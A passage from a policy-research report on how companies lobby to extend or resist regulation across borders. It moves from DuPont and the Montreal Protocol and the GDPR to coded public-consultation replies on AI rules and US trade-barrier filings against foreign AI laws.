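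DuPont fought further regulation even though it was now paying for a rule that its foreign rivals escaped, which seems the ideal reason to want the rule extended abroad. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped to organise an industry alliance against them. It also stopped funding research on substitutes, because customers would not pay more for them while CFCs were legal.

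DuPont changed its position in 1986. British scientists had discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica the year before, and industry officials now expected strict American rules unless they acted first. Two DuPont scientists concluded that growing CFC production would significantly deplete the ozone layer. In September the company came out in favour of international limits, and its European competitors suspected that it had made a technical breakthrough.

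The commercial case for regulation had also improved. CFCs had become a low-margin product with too many factories, while DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much and few companies to be able to make them. Buyers would accept the higher price because the gas was a small part of the price of a refrigerator. Only governments could create that market, by making CFCs scarce everywhere.

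DuPont still wanted a weak rule, with a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA and environmental groups wanted a phase-out within ten. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required a 50% cut in production by 2000, and DuPont supported it because it was milder than the rule the company expected from Washington. Its support also depended on assurances from American officials that the treaty would give European producers no advantage. The French producer Atochem opposed the treaty until the negotiations ended, according to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005).

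In March 1988, days after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. It later told Congress that it had decided voluntarily, based on the science. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the company had in effect made the choice in 1986, for commercial reasons. By 1988 both the science and DuPont's commercial interests favored stopping, so the announcement doesn't show which one drove the decision.

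Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), a substitute for CFCs, did less damage to ozone but still did some. When environmental groups sought to ban many HCFCs, DuPont urged Congress to hold back. Meanwhile, in 1991, it was encouraging the EPA to phase out CFCs faster. DuPont had an environmental argument, that users would keep using CFCs if they had nothing to switch to, but it had also planned to meet as much as 40% of future demand with HCFCs.

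Its British competitor ICI moved more decisively into chlorine-free substitutes. Falkner shows that most European governments came to demand an early end to HCFCs, while the United States held back. So governments' positions changed with what their own manufacturers could sell.

DuPont could not control what followed the Montreal Protocol. Congress limited HCFCs anyway and taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs, and electronics manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning instead of buying DuPont's replacement. The treaty's environmental results were much better. Every country has ratified it, and 99% of the substances it controls are no longer used, according to the International Science Council (2022).

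### Foreign companies and EU data protection

American companies lobbied their own Congress on bribery and CFCs, but they were lobbying a foreign government when the EU wrote its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The Commission proposed the GDPR in 2012, and it has applied since 2018. It covers companies anywhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU, so American technology companies had a lot at stake and lobbied to loosen it.

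Foreign companies lobbying the EU had the usual advantages of money, expertise and contacts. Kalyanpur and Newman (2019) argue in *The MNC‐Coalition Paradox* that these count for less when the public is paying attention. EU institutions then worry about their own legitimacy and listen to a wider range of groups, and campaigners can use a foreign company's lobbying power as an argument against it.

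The GDPR allows a test of business influence because public attention to privacy jumped partway through the negotiations, when Edward Snowden disclosed American surveillance programmes in 2013. An earlier conference abstract, *Transnational Policy-Making, Issue Salience, and the Development of Privacy Regulation*, describes a comparison of leaked business position papers with five main parts of the law. It concludes that American companies had the least influence on the most publicly contested policy. A match between a position paper and a law doesn't prove that the paper caused the wording. But lobbyists didn't cause Snowden's disclosures, so the change afterwards is more informative than a single comparison would be.

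A foreign company can try to get around this problem by lobbying alongside European companies that dislike the same clause. Those European companies have less reason to help if the clause costs their American competitors more than it costs them.

After the GDPR took effect, some companies it covered began to support similar rules elsewhere. Microsoft announced in May 2018 that it would extend the main GDPR rights to its customers worldwide. In March 2019 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, wrote in the *Washington Post* that more countries should adopt rules like the GDPR. That September, 51 chief executives from the Business Roundtable, an American business lobby, asked Congress for a national privacy law that would override state laws.

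Sunk costs could explain all three, because these companies had already built systems for handling Europeans' requests about their data and smaller American competitors without European customers had not. Microsoft's announcement is the strongest evidence of the three, since it committed the company to extra work. Zuckerberg's article required very little of Facebook, and it appeared when the company was under heavy pressure over its handling of users' data. The Business Roundtable's request was partly defensive, because California had passed its own privacy law in 2018 and other states were considering theirs.

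The GDPR, the EU's version of an import ban, restricts transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection. This gives those countries' governments a reason to copy EU law even if no company asks them to.

### How far AI resembles these cases

Companies that bore the cost of a rule their foreign rivals escaped did not lobby to extend it abroad for that reason alone. American manufacturers faced this disadvantage on bribery for a decade, and DuPont faced it on aerosols for about as long. Both resisted regulation during that time. They began to support extending the rules abroad once weakening them at home no longer looked possible. DuPont also had a more expensive product to sell, and Congress was willing to close the market to American shrimpers' foreign rivals.

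AI shares some of the conditions that helped earlier rules cross borders. Fewer than six large producers stood to gain from the CFC substitutes, and frontier AI also has few suppliers, which sell much the same models around the world. Regulators can also threaten access to their markets, since the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. That threat is weaker against a model whose files anyone can download, because customs officers can't stop copies at the border.

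The costs of AI testing rules look less favourably distributed than those of the ozone treaty. Maxwell and Briscoe warned against modelling climate policy on that treaty, because the CFC phase-out spread its costs thinly over many users and concentrated its gains on a few producers. They expected climate policy to do the reverse. AI testing rules are closer to the climate pattern, since they put most of the direct cost on a few developers and spread the safety benefit over everyone, unless developers can charge more for safer products.

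AI also lacks an agreed measure of how dangerous a model is. The Montreal negotiators could write a 50% cut into a treaty because producers were already reporting how much CFC they made, through a system that DuPont had helped to develop. An inspector can see whether a shrimp net has a trap door. For AI, the computing threshold in the New York and Illinois laws determines only which models are covered, and a model can exceed it whether it was tested well or badly. A company that lobbies for the same rule abroad therefore can't easily check that its rivals are meeting it. Most governments left enforcement of the bribery convention to the United States, even though its rule was clearer than AI's.

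The costs of AI rules are also less settled. By 1986 DuPont had a fair idea of what CFC substitutes would sell for, and by the 1990s American exporters had lived with the bribery law for well over a decade. AI developers have had little time to learn what the Commission will demand now that it can fine them, or what an Illinois audit will cost. The EU also just postponed its high-risk duties, which shows that AI rules can still be loosened. Voting to delay AI regulation is far less embarrassing for legislators than voting for bribery, so companies that dislike an AI rule have more reason to keep fighting it at home before they try to extend it abroad.

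## Answers to public consultations, coded and counted

The bribery and ozone cases depend on records that a few large companies and governments left over several decades. AI rules are too new to have such a record, but governments have already collected thousands of letters and questionnaires about them. They publish a plan, invite anyone to comment and, in many countries, post the replies. Researchers can sort the replies by sender and count what each group asked for.

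Consultations attract replies from charities, unions and small firms that rarely appear in histories of treaties, and everyone comments on the same plan within the same few weeks. But a reply is only a stated position, and its writer knows that officials, customers and competitors may read it.

### How researchers turn replies into numbers

In *AI Regulation in the European Union*, Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023) chose to study the consultation that the European Commission held between February and June 2020 on its White Paper, a set of policy options published a year before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Later rounds drew fewer replies and dealt with narrower proposals. The 2020 questionnaire also had numbered answers, which makes respondents easy to compare.

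The Commission received 1,216 replies. Tallberg and colleagues removed 460 that did not identify the sender, 119 from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens, which left 505.

The study sorted its 505 respondents into 201 companies and business associations, 109 NGOs (including consumer groups), 85 academic bodies and 110 others. The others included trade unions, public authorities and respondents that fitted no other group, so the study has no separate figure for unions. Sometimes a government's form makes grouping almost impossible. Colombia asked people who commented on its AI plans about their ethnicity, sex and disability rather than their employer, so Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, could not reliably match comments to organisations.

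Trade associations are hard to classify because they are usually non-profits whose members are companies. Tallberg and colleagues counted them as business. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, a study of submissions to the US government, counted them as civil society, along with JPMorgan Chase, PepsiCo and private citizens. The "civil society" categories in the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

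Tallberg and colleagues averaged each respondent's answers to six questions about worries, such as that AI may endanger safety or breach fundamental rights, into an index of concern. They averaged the answers to six other questions, about possible legal requirements, into an index of preferred stringency. Both indexes run from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"). Averaging six answers reduces the effect of any one oddly worded question.

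Somebody has to label free-text answers by category before they can be counted, and language models now do much of this work. Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable by Design*, used one to label 4,322 submissions about a planned EU law, the Digital Fairness Act, and attached verbatim quotations to the labels so that readers could check them. The model also identified topics that the researchers had not listed, such as age verification.

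Labels are worth little if a second coder would have chosen others. Raw agreement can flatter the coders, though. Suppose two people sort 100 comments into "support" and "oppose" and agree on 86. If each of them marked half the comments as support, chance alone would have produced agreement on about 50. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

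κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The coders agreed on 86 of the 100 comments. Chance would have produced agreement on 50, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.72. If each coder had marked 90 comments as oppose, chance would have produced agreement on 82, and agreeing on 86 would give a kappa of 0.22.

Carvão and colleagues checked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo against another language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The two agreed on about 99% of institution types and about 85% of "worldviews", the six outlooks on AI used to sort the submissions. But about 97% of the submissions the researchers kept belong to a single institution type. If the compared submissions had the same mix, chance would produce about 95% agreement on institution type, and kappa would be roughly 0.8. That is still good agreement, but it does not show that either model was right, since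 both can make the same mistake.

The last step is a regression, which estimates how far a respondent's group shifts the expected score. For stringency, Tallberg and colleagues estimated:

stringency = 4.55 − 0.36 × business + 0.18 × NGO + 0.22 × other

Each group term equals 1 for members of that group and 0 for everyone else. Academics are the baseline, at 4.55, and businesses score about 0.36 lower.

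Differences between countries could distort the comparison between business and other groups. Finnish respondents were more relaxed about AI than most, so if Finland had sent an unusually large share of the companies, companies in general would look more relaxed than they are. Tallberg and colleagues checked for this by using country fixed effects, which compare respondents only with others from the same country, and found the same gap between business and the rest. Their main results also account for likely similarities among replies from the same country, which would otherwise make the estimates look more precise than they are.

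### What the Commission heard in 2020

| Group | Respondents | Concern about AI (1–5) | Preferred stringency (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 201 | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 85 | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs | 109 | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other | 110 | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Some respondents skipped questions, so the averages are based on slightly more than 400 replies. Businesses worried less than the other groups and wanted milder rules, and both differences are unlikely to be due to chance. But even businesses rated the legal requirements above 4 on average. Group membership accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in scores, so replies differed far more within groups than between them.

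Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions. The Commission asked how important it was for a law to require, among other things, good training data, accurate systems and human oversight. Few companies would want to tell a regulator that accuracy is unimportant. Respondents could also call a requirement important without saying how much testing they would pay for or who should check it.

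On individual questions, businesses were 0.55 points less supportive than academics of mandatory human oversight, but only 0.23 points less supportive of a duty to give information about a system's purpose. That would make sense if companies object most to continuing costs, because a person has to supervise a system for as long as it runs, while a company can write a description once. The difference is suggestive at most, and Tallberg and colleagues stress how similar the six results are.

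Disagreements were sharper in the free-text answers. PICUM, a Brussels NGO that works on the rights of undocumented migrants, wanted a trusted outsider to check compliance instead of letting companies assess themselves. The Computer and Communications Industry Association warned that strict liability would discourage innovation. Both could have rated "clear liability and safety rules" 4 or 5 without agreeing on any particular rule.

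Technology firms and other businesses wanted similarly strict rules, with stringency scores of 4.06 and 4.22. A gap at least this large would appear about 40% of the time if the two groups really agreed (p = 0.4). The Commission's 2020 consultation listed the requirements without saying who would have to meet them, so the replies do not show whether developers and users of AI would each prefer the other to carry the duties.

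Tallberg and colleagues also report that technology firms are 0.4 points less worried about AI than other businesses, but the difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Their appendix labels the two groups the other way round, which would make technology firms more worried, so the direction of the difference is also doubtful.

The gap between business and everyone else grew with the strength of a country's AI industry, which Tallberg and colleagues measured with the commercial part of the Global AI Index, on a scale from 0 to 10. They estimate that the gap in concern widens by about 0.06 points for each point on the index, from about 0.3 in a country with almost no AI industry to 0.9 in a country at the top of the scale. They had expected this because they thought companies in countries with strong AI industries had more to gain from a European AI market, and campaigners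 there had already seen more of what could go wrong. They report a similar increase for stringency, but only the result for concern is statistically significant at the 5% level.

Each respondent gets the index score of the country it gave as its location, which isn't always where the company comes from. Fujitsu, a Japanese firm, gave Belgium. Many lobbyists have an office in Brussels, so Tallberg and colleagues repeated the analysis without any Belgian respondents, and the results held.

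They also put the 119 non-EU respondents back in. The results changed little, and the gap between business and the rest appeared outside the EU too. This part of the study is the most relevant to extraterritorial scope, since foreign companies that responded presumably expected the law to affect them. But the check compares business with non-business respondents, not American companies with European ones, so it cannot show whether companies resist a foreign regulator more than their own.

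The Commission didn't ask whether the EU should apply its rules abroad or encourage other governments to copy them. The trade association DigitalEurope came closest to the subject. Tallberg and colleagues quote its wish to "avoid burdensome requirements for companies serving markets across the world". An exporter could sincerely want that and still want any remaining requirements to apply to its foreign competitors.

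The replies also predate ChatGPT's release by more than two years, so they contain little about the duties on general-purpose models, which now matter most to frontier developers. A company that wanted strict rules for recruitment software in 2020 may have taken a different view once its main product was a chatbot.

### Who takes the trouble to answer

Organisations choose whether to answer consultations, so the respondents may not be representative. Nobody has a list of all the organisations with a stake in AI, so Tallberg and colleagues could not work out how far the 505 organisations in their sample differed from the rest, and they are cautious about generalising beyond them. They saw no severe imbalances among groups or countries, apart from the large number of respondents from Belgium.

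The mix of respondents can vary widely between countries. Aaronson and Moreno studied consultations in Australia, the United States and Colombia, which drew 510, 326 and 73 responses respectively. The American consultation was about whether developers should release the internal files of powerful models, and individuals sent 74% of the comments. Individuals sent 36% of the responses that Australia published. In Colombia, academics sent 57.5% of the responses, and the researchers could class only one respondent as an individual. Aaronson and Moreno attribute the differences partly to how each government publicised its consultation and designed its form.

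An average across all respondents depends on who happened to hear about the consultation. Comparing groups within one consultation is safer, but respondents still choose whether to reply. A small firm that is content with a proposed law has little reason to write in, so the small firms that do are likely to be less happy with it than other small firms.

### Consultations that asked about international rules

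Two European bodies have asked directly about AI rules meant to apply in many countries. One was a committee of the Council of Europe, which in 2021 asked institutions what a legal framework for AI should contain. The Council of Europe is the human rights organisation behind the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. Its *CAHAI multi-stakeholder consultation* page lists the published replies. There were 260, including 49 from state-based respondents, according to the minutes of one of its working groups.

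*AI policy, message delivered*, a summary by ECNL, a civil society organisation that works on non-profit law, describes the answers as clear support for a legally binding instrument. The proposals with strong backing included a centre of expertise on AI and human rights, favoured by 87%, and help for countries to ratify and apply the Council's agreements, favoured by 80%. The second is more relevant to extending rules across borders. Both figures are totals, so they don't show whether companies supported the proposals as strongly as campaigners did.

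Global Partners Digital (2021), a campaign group, complained that on the most important points the questionnaire only let respondents rank options or agree or disagree with broad statements. It added that the committee had excluded individuals and done little to publicise the consultation outside Europe, which matters because non-European countries could join the treaty.

In 2024 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) proposed a voluntary code on the cyber security of AI, followed by a global standard based on it at a European standards body. The consultation document, *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, covers threats to AI systems and leaves wider safety questions to other parts of government. According to DSIT's *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI*, 80% of the 123 respondents supported the two-part plan, and each of the code's 12 principles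 had between 83% and 90% support.

In the published answers, respondents disagreed most about the national half of the plan. The trade association techUK (2024) reported that some of its members agreed with the approach, but most of those who contributed saw no need for a new national code. A count of responses gives an association that consulted many companies the same weight as a single consultant.

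DSIT's question also combined two proposals. In a copy of the questionnaire on the website of the IET, a professional body for engineers, the government describes the voluntary code and the global standard together, then asks whether respondents agree. A company that wanted the standard but not the code had no simple way to say so. Wanting only the standard would fit the prediction that companies prefer one common rule to several national ones, although techUK's members may just have wanted fewer codes of any kind. The form asked where each organisation had its headquarters, so the government could have compared British with foreign respondents, but the 80% figure combines them.

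### The evidence that groups give American regulators

American agencies tend to ask open questions, and people reply with letters. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied 40 proposed federal rules and requests for information about AI from ten agencies. They collected 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing comments shorter than two pages, attachments without usable text, and near-identical letters from mass campaigns. Removing the campaign letters affects campaign groups and unions, whose main method may be to get thousands of members to send the same letter.

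Tran and colleagues looked at the evidence each commenter cited. Four people marked citations in a small sample by hand, agreeing on their locations with a kappa of 0.71, and then labelled another 101 documents as a test set. The researchers then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, search all the comments. On the test set, it found about 90% of the sentences that contained citations, and 82% of those it returned were correct. It found only 65% of commenters' affiliations, which the researchers needed to classify commenters when the official records lacked them.

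Among comments of the same length, those from universities had 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times, government bodies 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Businesses mostly cited websites. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, and trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues see the difference in legal citations as a possible division of labour. A company can describe its experience in general terms and leave the legal argument to its trade association. If so, a researcher who codes only the companies' own comments will miss their most specific demands.

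The researchers looked for information capture, in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can match. They found little sign of it in public comments, though they note that companies can also use lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. Businesses as a group did not cite their own work more often than other commenters did. More than half of all self-citations came from 38 of the 779 commenters, including civil society groups and universities as well as companies.

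Tran and colleagues call civil society groups "honest brokers" because the groups cite many kinds of sources and so may widen an agency's choices. The data support the claim about varied sources better than the claim about wider choices, since a campaign group could cite thirty reports that all reach the conclusion it wanted. The study did not record what each commenter argued or how they used their citations, so it doesn't show who was for or against a rule.

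### Submissions to the US AI Action Plan

The largest set of comments comes from early 2025, when the Trump administration asked for ideas for a national AI Action Plan. NITRD, the federal research coordination office, published 10,068 submissions after removing duplicates and irrelevant ones. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, analysed them in *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) and found that about 93% came from individuals. Around 95% of those concerned AI and copyright, often AI's effect on artists.

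Only 721 responses came from organisations, and IFP used AI to help extract 4,784 recommendations from them. Of these, 605 concerned evidence of AI's risks, including calls for standard tests, outside audits and incident reporting, which would become AI safety rules if governments adopted them. Frontier developers tended to avoid that topic and wrote more about infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement.

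Carvão and colleagues used a language model to sort the whole set. It put 16 submissions under Big Tech, 249 under Small Tech and 9,318 under civil society, and discarded 485 as too vague or off-topic. Civil society here includes thousands of individuals, so its totals reflect the views of artists more than those of consumer or rights groups. The results also depend on the model's instructions, which told it to class any submission that stressed American leadership against foreign competitors as the view of a "National Security Hawk", even if it also discussed risk.

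The close reading of 45 submissions shows more clearly where interest groups stand. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon stressed speed and competitiveness, while Microsoft and IBM stressed trust, documentation and voluntary standards. Venture capital firms opposed regulation most strongly. Unlike the other developers, Anthropic asked the government to require tests for national security risks, a difference that an average for frontier developers would hide.

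The submissions' positions on common rules mostly match what theory predicted. Google, Meta and several investors wanted federal law to override state AI laws, and the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, wanted one harmonised standard aligned with international bodies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, viewed the states' efforts favourably. The companies generally wanted the single rule to be light or voluntary, so they might not support a strict one.

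The submissions also fit part of the prediction about developers and users. IBM wanted the law to distinguish the duties of AI developers from those of deployers, with controls on the riskiest uses. But Johnson & Johnson, which uses AI in healthcare, asked for voluntary standards and did not try to shift binding duties onto developers.

Several companies did want American rules or practices to spread. Meta asked for help exporting open models, partly to extend American technical standards. Anthropic proposed agreements under which countries at high risk of chip smuggling would align their export controls with those of the United States. Export controls are not AI safety rules, but Anthropic was asking its own government to get other countries to adopt a rule the company supports at home.

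*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the submissions with the final plan using topic modelling, in which software finds groups of words that tend to appear together. It found that the plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development, and gave less space to individuals' worries about AI's effect on their lives.

That resemblance is weak evidence of influence. The president had called for removing barriers to American AI leadership before anyone commented, so companies that wanted deregulation were agreeing with a decision already made. Agencies can also acknowledge a comment without acting on it. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which roughly two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

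*A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that several respondents asked the government to protect American companies from foreign regulation. Companies also make this request in formal complaints to trade officials. Google wanted future trade agreements to reflect its position that governments "should generally not impose regulatory checkpoints on the development of underlying AI models." Google was opposing foreign requirements on model developers while leaving room for rules on the businesses that use the models.

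## Complaints to trade officials about foreign AI rules

Every autumn the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates American trade agreements, asks the public which foreign laws get in the way of American exports. This gives American companies that want protection from foreign regulation a regular chance to object, unlike the one-off request for ideas behind the AI Action Plan. A reply that objects to a law is a trade barrier filing, and whoever submits one is in effect asking the US government to put pressure on another government.

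These filings fill a gap left by the European Commission's 2020 consultation, which didn't ask about applying rules abroad. Each filer must name a country and a measure and sign the filing. The procedure is one-sided by design, because USTR asks for obstacles and a company content with the AI Act has nothing to report.

### From a complaint to a tariff

Each September, USTR publishes a call for comments. The notice from USTR (2025) asked about significant barriers to American exports and investment abroad, with replies due by 30 October. USTR opened the latest round on 14 September 2026. Officials combine the replies with information from other agencies and American embassies. They use this to write the National Trade Estimate, a yearly report on foreign trade barriers that must reach the president and Congress by 31 March, as USTR (2026) explains.

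The National Trade Estimate has no legal force, but American officials use it in making trade policy. Cassidy Levy Kent's *Next Foreign Trade Barrier Report May Inform US Trade Negotiations* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, reports that the Trump administration relied extensively on the previous edition when setting tariff policy. According to Spiegelman (2026), in *USTR*, the 2026 edition also records promises that countries made in recent trade deals, so officials can use it to check whether those countries have kept those promises.

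The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members are technology companies, says that filings like its own are one of the main things USTR uses to decide which barriers to include (CCIA, 2025). This is plausible, but CCIA writes such filings for its members, so it has a reason to emphasize their influence.

The threat behind the list usually comes from Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. It lets USTR impose tariffs if it investigates a foreign practice and finds it unreasonable and a burden on American commerce, even if the practice breaks no treaty. National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) describes one set of cases. In March 2026 USTR opened investigations into 16 economies over surplus manufacturing capacity. In November it ruled against 14 of them and proposed tariffs of up to 15% on goods from the EU and South Korea. It also proposed higher rates, 20% for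 the EU and 25% for Korea, if talks do not satisfy it. Companies can comment until 5 January 2027.

These tariffs would apply to all goods from each economy, apart from listed exemptions. The American shrimp ban, by contrast, fell on the foreign boats that lacked turtle protection. If Washington used a broad tariff against an AI law, a German machine maker barely affected by that law would have a reason to ask its government to repeal the law.

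Section 301 has also become more important to the administration since February 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs the president had imposed under emergency powers. USTR has been replacing them with Section 301 tariffs and needs findings to support these, so a detailed complaint already on file is more useful than before. USTR has posted one association's 2025 filing on its website as an exhibit in its Section 301 papers on Coupang, an online retailer that operates in Korea.

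A business complaint can also become an official finding, which the business can cite in its next complaint. The Council for Innovation Promotion, a coalition that campaigns for strong patents, praised USTR for acting against Brazil under Section 301 over slow patent examination and counterfeiting. In its *Comments Regarding Foreign Trade Barriers to U.S. Exports for 2027 Reporting* (2026), the coalition then asked the agency to include its findings from that case in the next National Trade Estimate.

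Digital services taxes show how industry complaints can lead a foreign government to repeal a law. The taxes apply to the revenue of online companies, and most of the companies that pay them are American. Trade associations complained about Canada's tax for years, and in 2025 Canada rescinded it as a condition of continuing trade talks with Washington. CCIA also credits the administration with removing enacted or proposed taxes in India, Pakistan and New Zealand. No foreign government has yet repealed an AI safety rule in this way, and no USTR announcement from mid-January to mid-November 2026 mentions a foreign AI law in its title.

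### What the associations ask for

On 12 March 2025, CCIA, the US Chamber of Commerce and other lobby groups wrote to President Trump, asking his government to "assertively engage foreign governments to deter adoption of detrimental AI policies", according to Stieffatre's *Digital and tech industry urges Donald Trump to oppose European AI regulations*. They objected to the AI Act's burden on American companies and warned that other countries might treat it as a global template. They wanted Washington to prevent this spread of EU-style law, known as a de jure Brussels effect.

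As with the AI Action Plan, the groups asked for something the administration already favoured, so the letter is poor evidence of their influence. Before the letter arrived, the administration had criticised the EU for over-regulating AI and threatened tariffs over the enforcement of European digital rules.

In July, while Washington was negotiating with the EU, nine associations signed a letter about the AI Act and the EU's competition, content and privacy laws (NFTC, 2025). The signatories included the National Foreign Trade Council (NFTC), a business group, as well as CCIA and the US Chamber. They asked for explicit commitments on thresholds, fines and overlapping enforcement, and wanted the EU to stop promoting these laws in third countries.

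The nine associations' last request, to limit what European officials could recommend to a country such as Brazil, is unusual because it goes beyond the AI Act's cost in Europe. They may have made it because a law is much harder to get rid of once thirty countries have copied it than when it only affects business in Europe.

The associations support cross-border rules that follow the American model, which on AI consists mostly of voluntary standards. The March letter urged the United States to shape the AI agenda in international bodies rather than leave it to others. The Consumer Technology Association (2025), which represents more than 1,200 companies, told USTR that it had successfully supported putting American-style protections for internet platforms into trade agreements with Mexico, Canada and Japan. It also asked Canada to align its AI bill with the American approach, citing a voluntary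 risk framework from a US standards agency.

The association criticizes foreign AI bills in more detail in its country entries. It objects that Brazil's bill, which had passed the Senate, labels too many uses as high-risk and makes developers of general-purpose models comply in full even when their customers' uses are low-risk. It also objects to a draft regulation in Ecuador that would require human supervision, traceability and audits, and would ban some uses outright, including generating synthetic content. It complains that neither Brazil nor the EU clearly divides duties between the companies that build AI and the companies that use it.

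That complaint fits part of the prediction that developers and users would each want the other to carry the duties. But the Consumer Technology Association doesn't say which side should carry more. Its members include both, so asking only for clarity may be the only position they all share.

CCIA has also used the Special 301 review, in which USTR examines how well other countries protect American intellectual property. Its January 2026 submission had a new section on AI regulations and licensing mandates in Brazil, India and the EU (CCIA, 2026). To fit AI laws into a review of intellectual property, CCIA objects to the disclosure they could require. Under the heading of forced technology transfer, its *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2026) warns about laws that could make AI companies reveal know-how and trade secrets, particularly details of their training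 data.

A regulator and a rights holder might want the same information, the regulator to judge whether a model is dangerous and the rights holder to find out whether a developer copied a book. CCIA's objection covers both purposes, so a copyright complaint may also become an argument against safety rules that require disclosure.

The submission also objects to "discriminatory computational thresholds" in South Korea. New York and Illinois use a computing threshold too, and New York's is clearly not meant to keep American companies out. A threshold may apply mostly to American developers only because they train most of the largest models. CCIA would have a stronger case if Korean developers of the same size escaped the duties, or if Korean legislators had said they were targeting Americans. It has similar evidence of intent for taxes. *State of Play on Key Digital Trade Barriers* (CCIA, 2025)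 cites a French amendment that presented a higher digital tax as a response to American tariffs.

### How many complaints concern AI safety

CCIA's October 2025 filing listed 516 digital trade barriers in 61 countries. Its announcement names platform regulation, digital taxes, data storage rules and barriers to AI development among the main types, but doesn't give a number for each. The total includes both proposals and enacted laws (CCIA, 2026).

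The Consumer Technology Association's filing from the same day is short enough to count by hand. It has 78 entries, which fall roughly as follows:

| Subject | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI rules | 4 | EU AI Act; AI bills in Brazil and Canada; draft regulation in Ecuador |
| Data storage and transfer | 17 | China's data laws; Vietnam's data localisation |
| Tax | About 14 | Digital services taxes in France, Spain and the UK |
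| Competition and platforms | 10 | EU Digital Markets Act; Korean platform bills |
| Everything else | About 33 | Customs delays, tariffs, streaming quotas, court reform |

AI rules account for about 5% of the entries, and safety for less than that. In the entry on Brazil, the association says it is particularly concerned about copyright, because the bill would make developers pay for Brazilian works and disclose their use in training. NFTC's *2026 National Trade Estimate (NTE) Comments* (2025) also gives priority to copyright. Its opening pages raise three problems that affect technology exporters in several countries. Two involve customs procedures, and the third is copyright law that limits the material available for AI training.

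Judging by their headings, the autumn 2026 filings had not moved towards AI safety. C4IP's filing covers patents and other intellectual property in eight jurisdictions. Balbontin and Nagrath (2026) wrote *Comments of ITIF* for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that describes itself as independent and nonpartisan. Their headings cover Canadian streaming, Brazilian digital markets, Indonesian copyright, Korean delivery apps and fines on American companies. They also argue that the EU's trade practices merit a Section 301 investigation. CCIA (2026) announced its new list of digital trade barriers on 28 October.

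The count shows that AI safety is a small part of the associations' effort with trade officials. Companies may still care a lot about AI safety rules. Fewer countries have such rules than have data laws, and many of the AI Act's duties have not started, while a tax takes money now. One entry on the AI Act could also matter more to a frontier developer than ten on customs forms.

The filings also contain outdated material. In its entry on the AI Act, the Consumer Technology Association says that the EU adopted the Act in August 2024, but a few lines later it describes the Act as a proposal on which Parliament and the Council disagree, and says that adoption could come "as early as November". Somebody apparently updated only the first paragraph. Most of the entry is about high-risk systems, and only one sentence covers general-purpose models.

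The association's text is weak evidence for or against the prediction that Washington would complain more about EU duties on frontier models than about duties on high-risk uses. The association puts more emphasis on duties on high-risk uses, but its text seems to predate the final rules on general-purpose models, and many of its members make or sell devices.

### What the filings leave out

A trade barrier filing is a signed, dated public record in which an association names the law it wants changed. Researchers can compare it with what the same association tells officials in Brussels and check a year later whether the law changed.

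An association files on behalf of all its members, and the Consumer Technology Association says that 80% of its members are start-ups or small and medium-sized companies. Its entries on Korea name the companies with a grievance, including Google, Netflix and Coupang, but its entries on AI rules name no companies. Readers therefore can't tell whether the complaint about Ecuador came from a camera maker, a frontier developer or no particular member. The entries also wouldn't show whether any members support the AI Act.

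A letter signed by nine associations may represent far fewer than nine independent judgments. The Consumer Technology Association and NFTC describe Australia's plan to regulate digital platforms in almost identical wording, including the expected date of the draft law. A company that belongs to both may have supplied the text, or one association may have borrowed from the other. NFTC also cites "industry estimates" against the plan that link to a CCIA study.

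CCIA says that EU digital regulation could cost American companies up to $2.2 trillion by 2030 if it is left unchecked. Spread over ten years, that would be $220 billion a year, more than the $200 billion of digitally enabled services that CCIA reports the United States exported to the euro area in 2024. The comparison is rough, because American companies also sell through European subsidiaries and the EU is larger than the euro area, but an estimate this large still needs a very good explanation. It also covers all EU digital regulation, with no separate figure for the AI Act, and leaves out any protection the rules provide.

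### The EU from complaint to result

The EU's AI Act is the best example for tracing a complaint from start to finish, because it appears at nearly every stage. Associations had complained about it by early 2025. It then appeared in the 2025 National Trade Estimate, according to *Comments to USTR on the National Trade Estimate Report*, a filing by Public Citizen, an American consumer group that wanted the Act removed from the estimate. The nine associations named the Act again in July.

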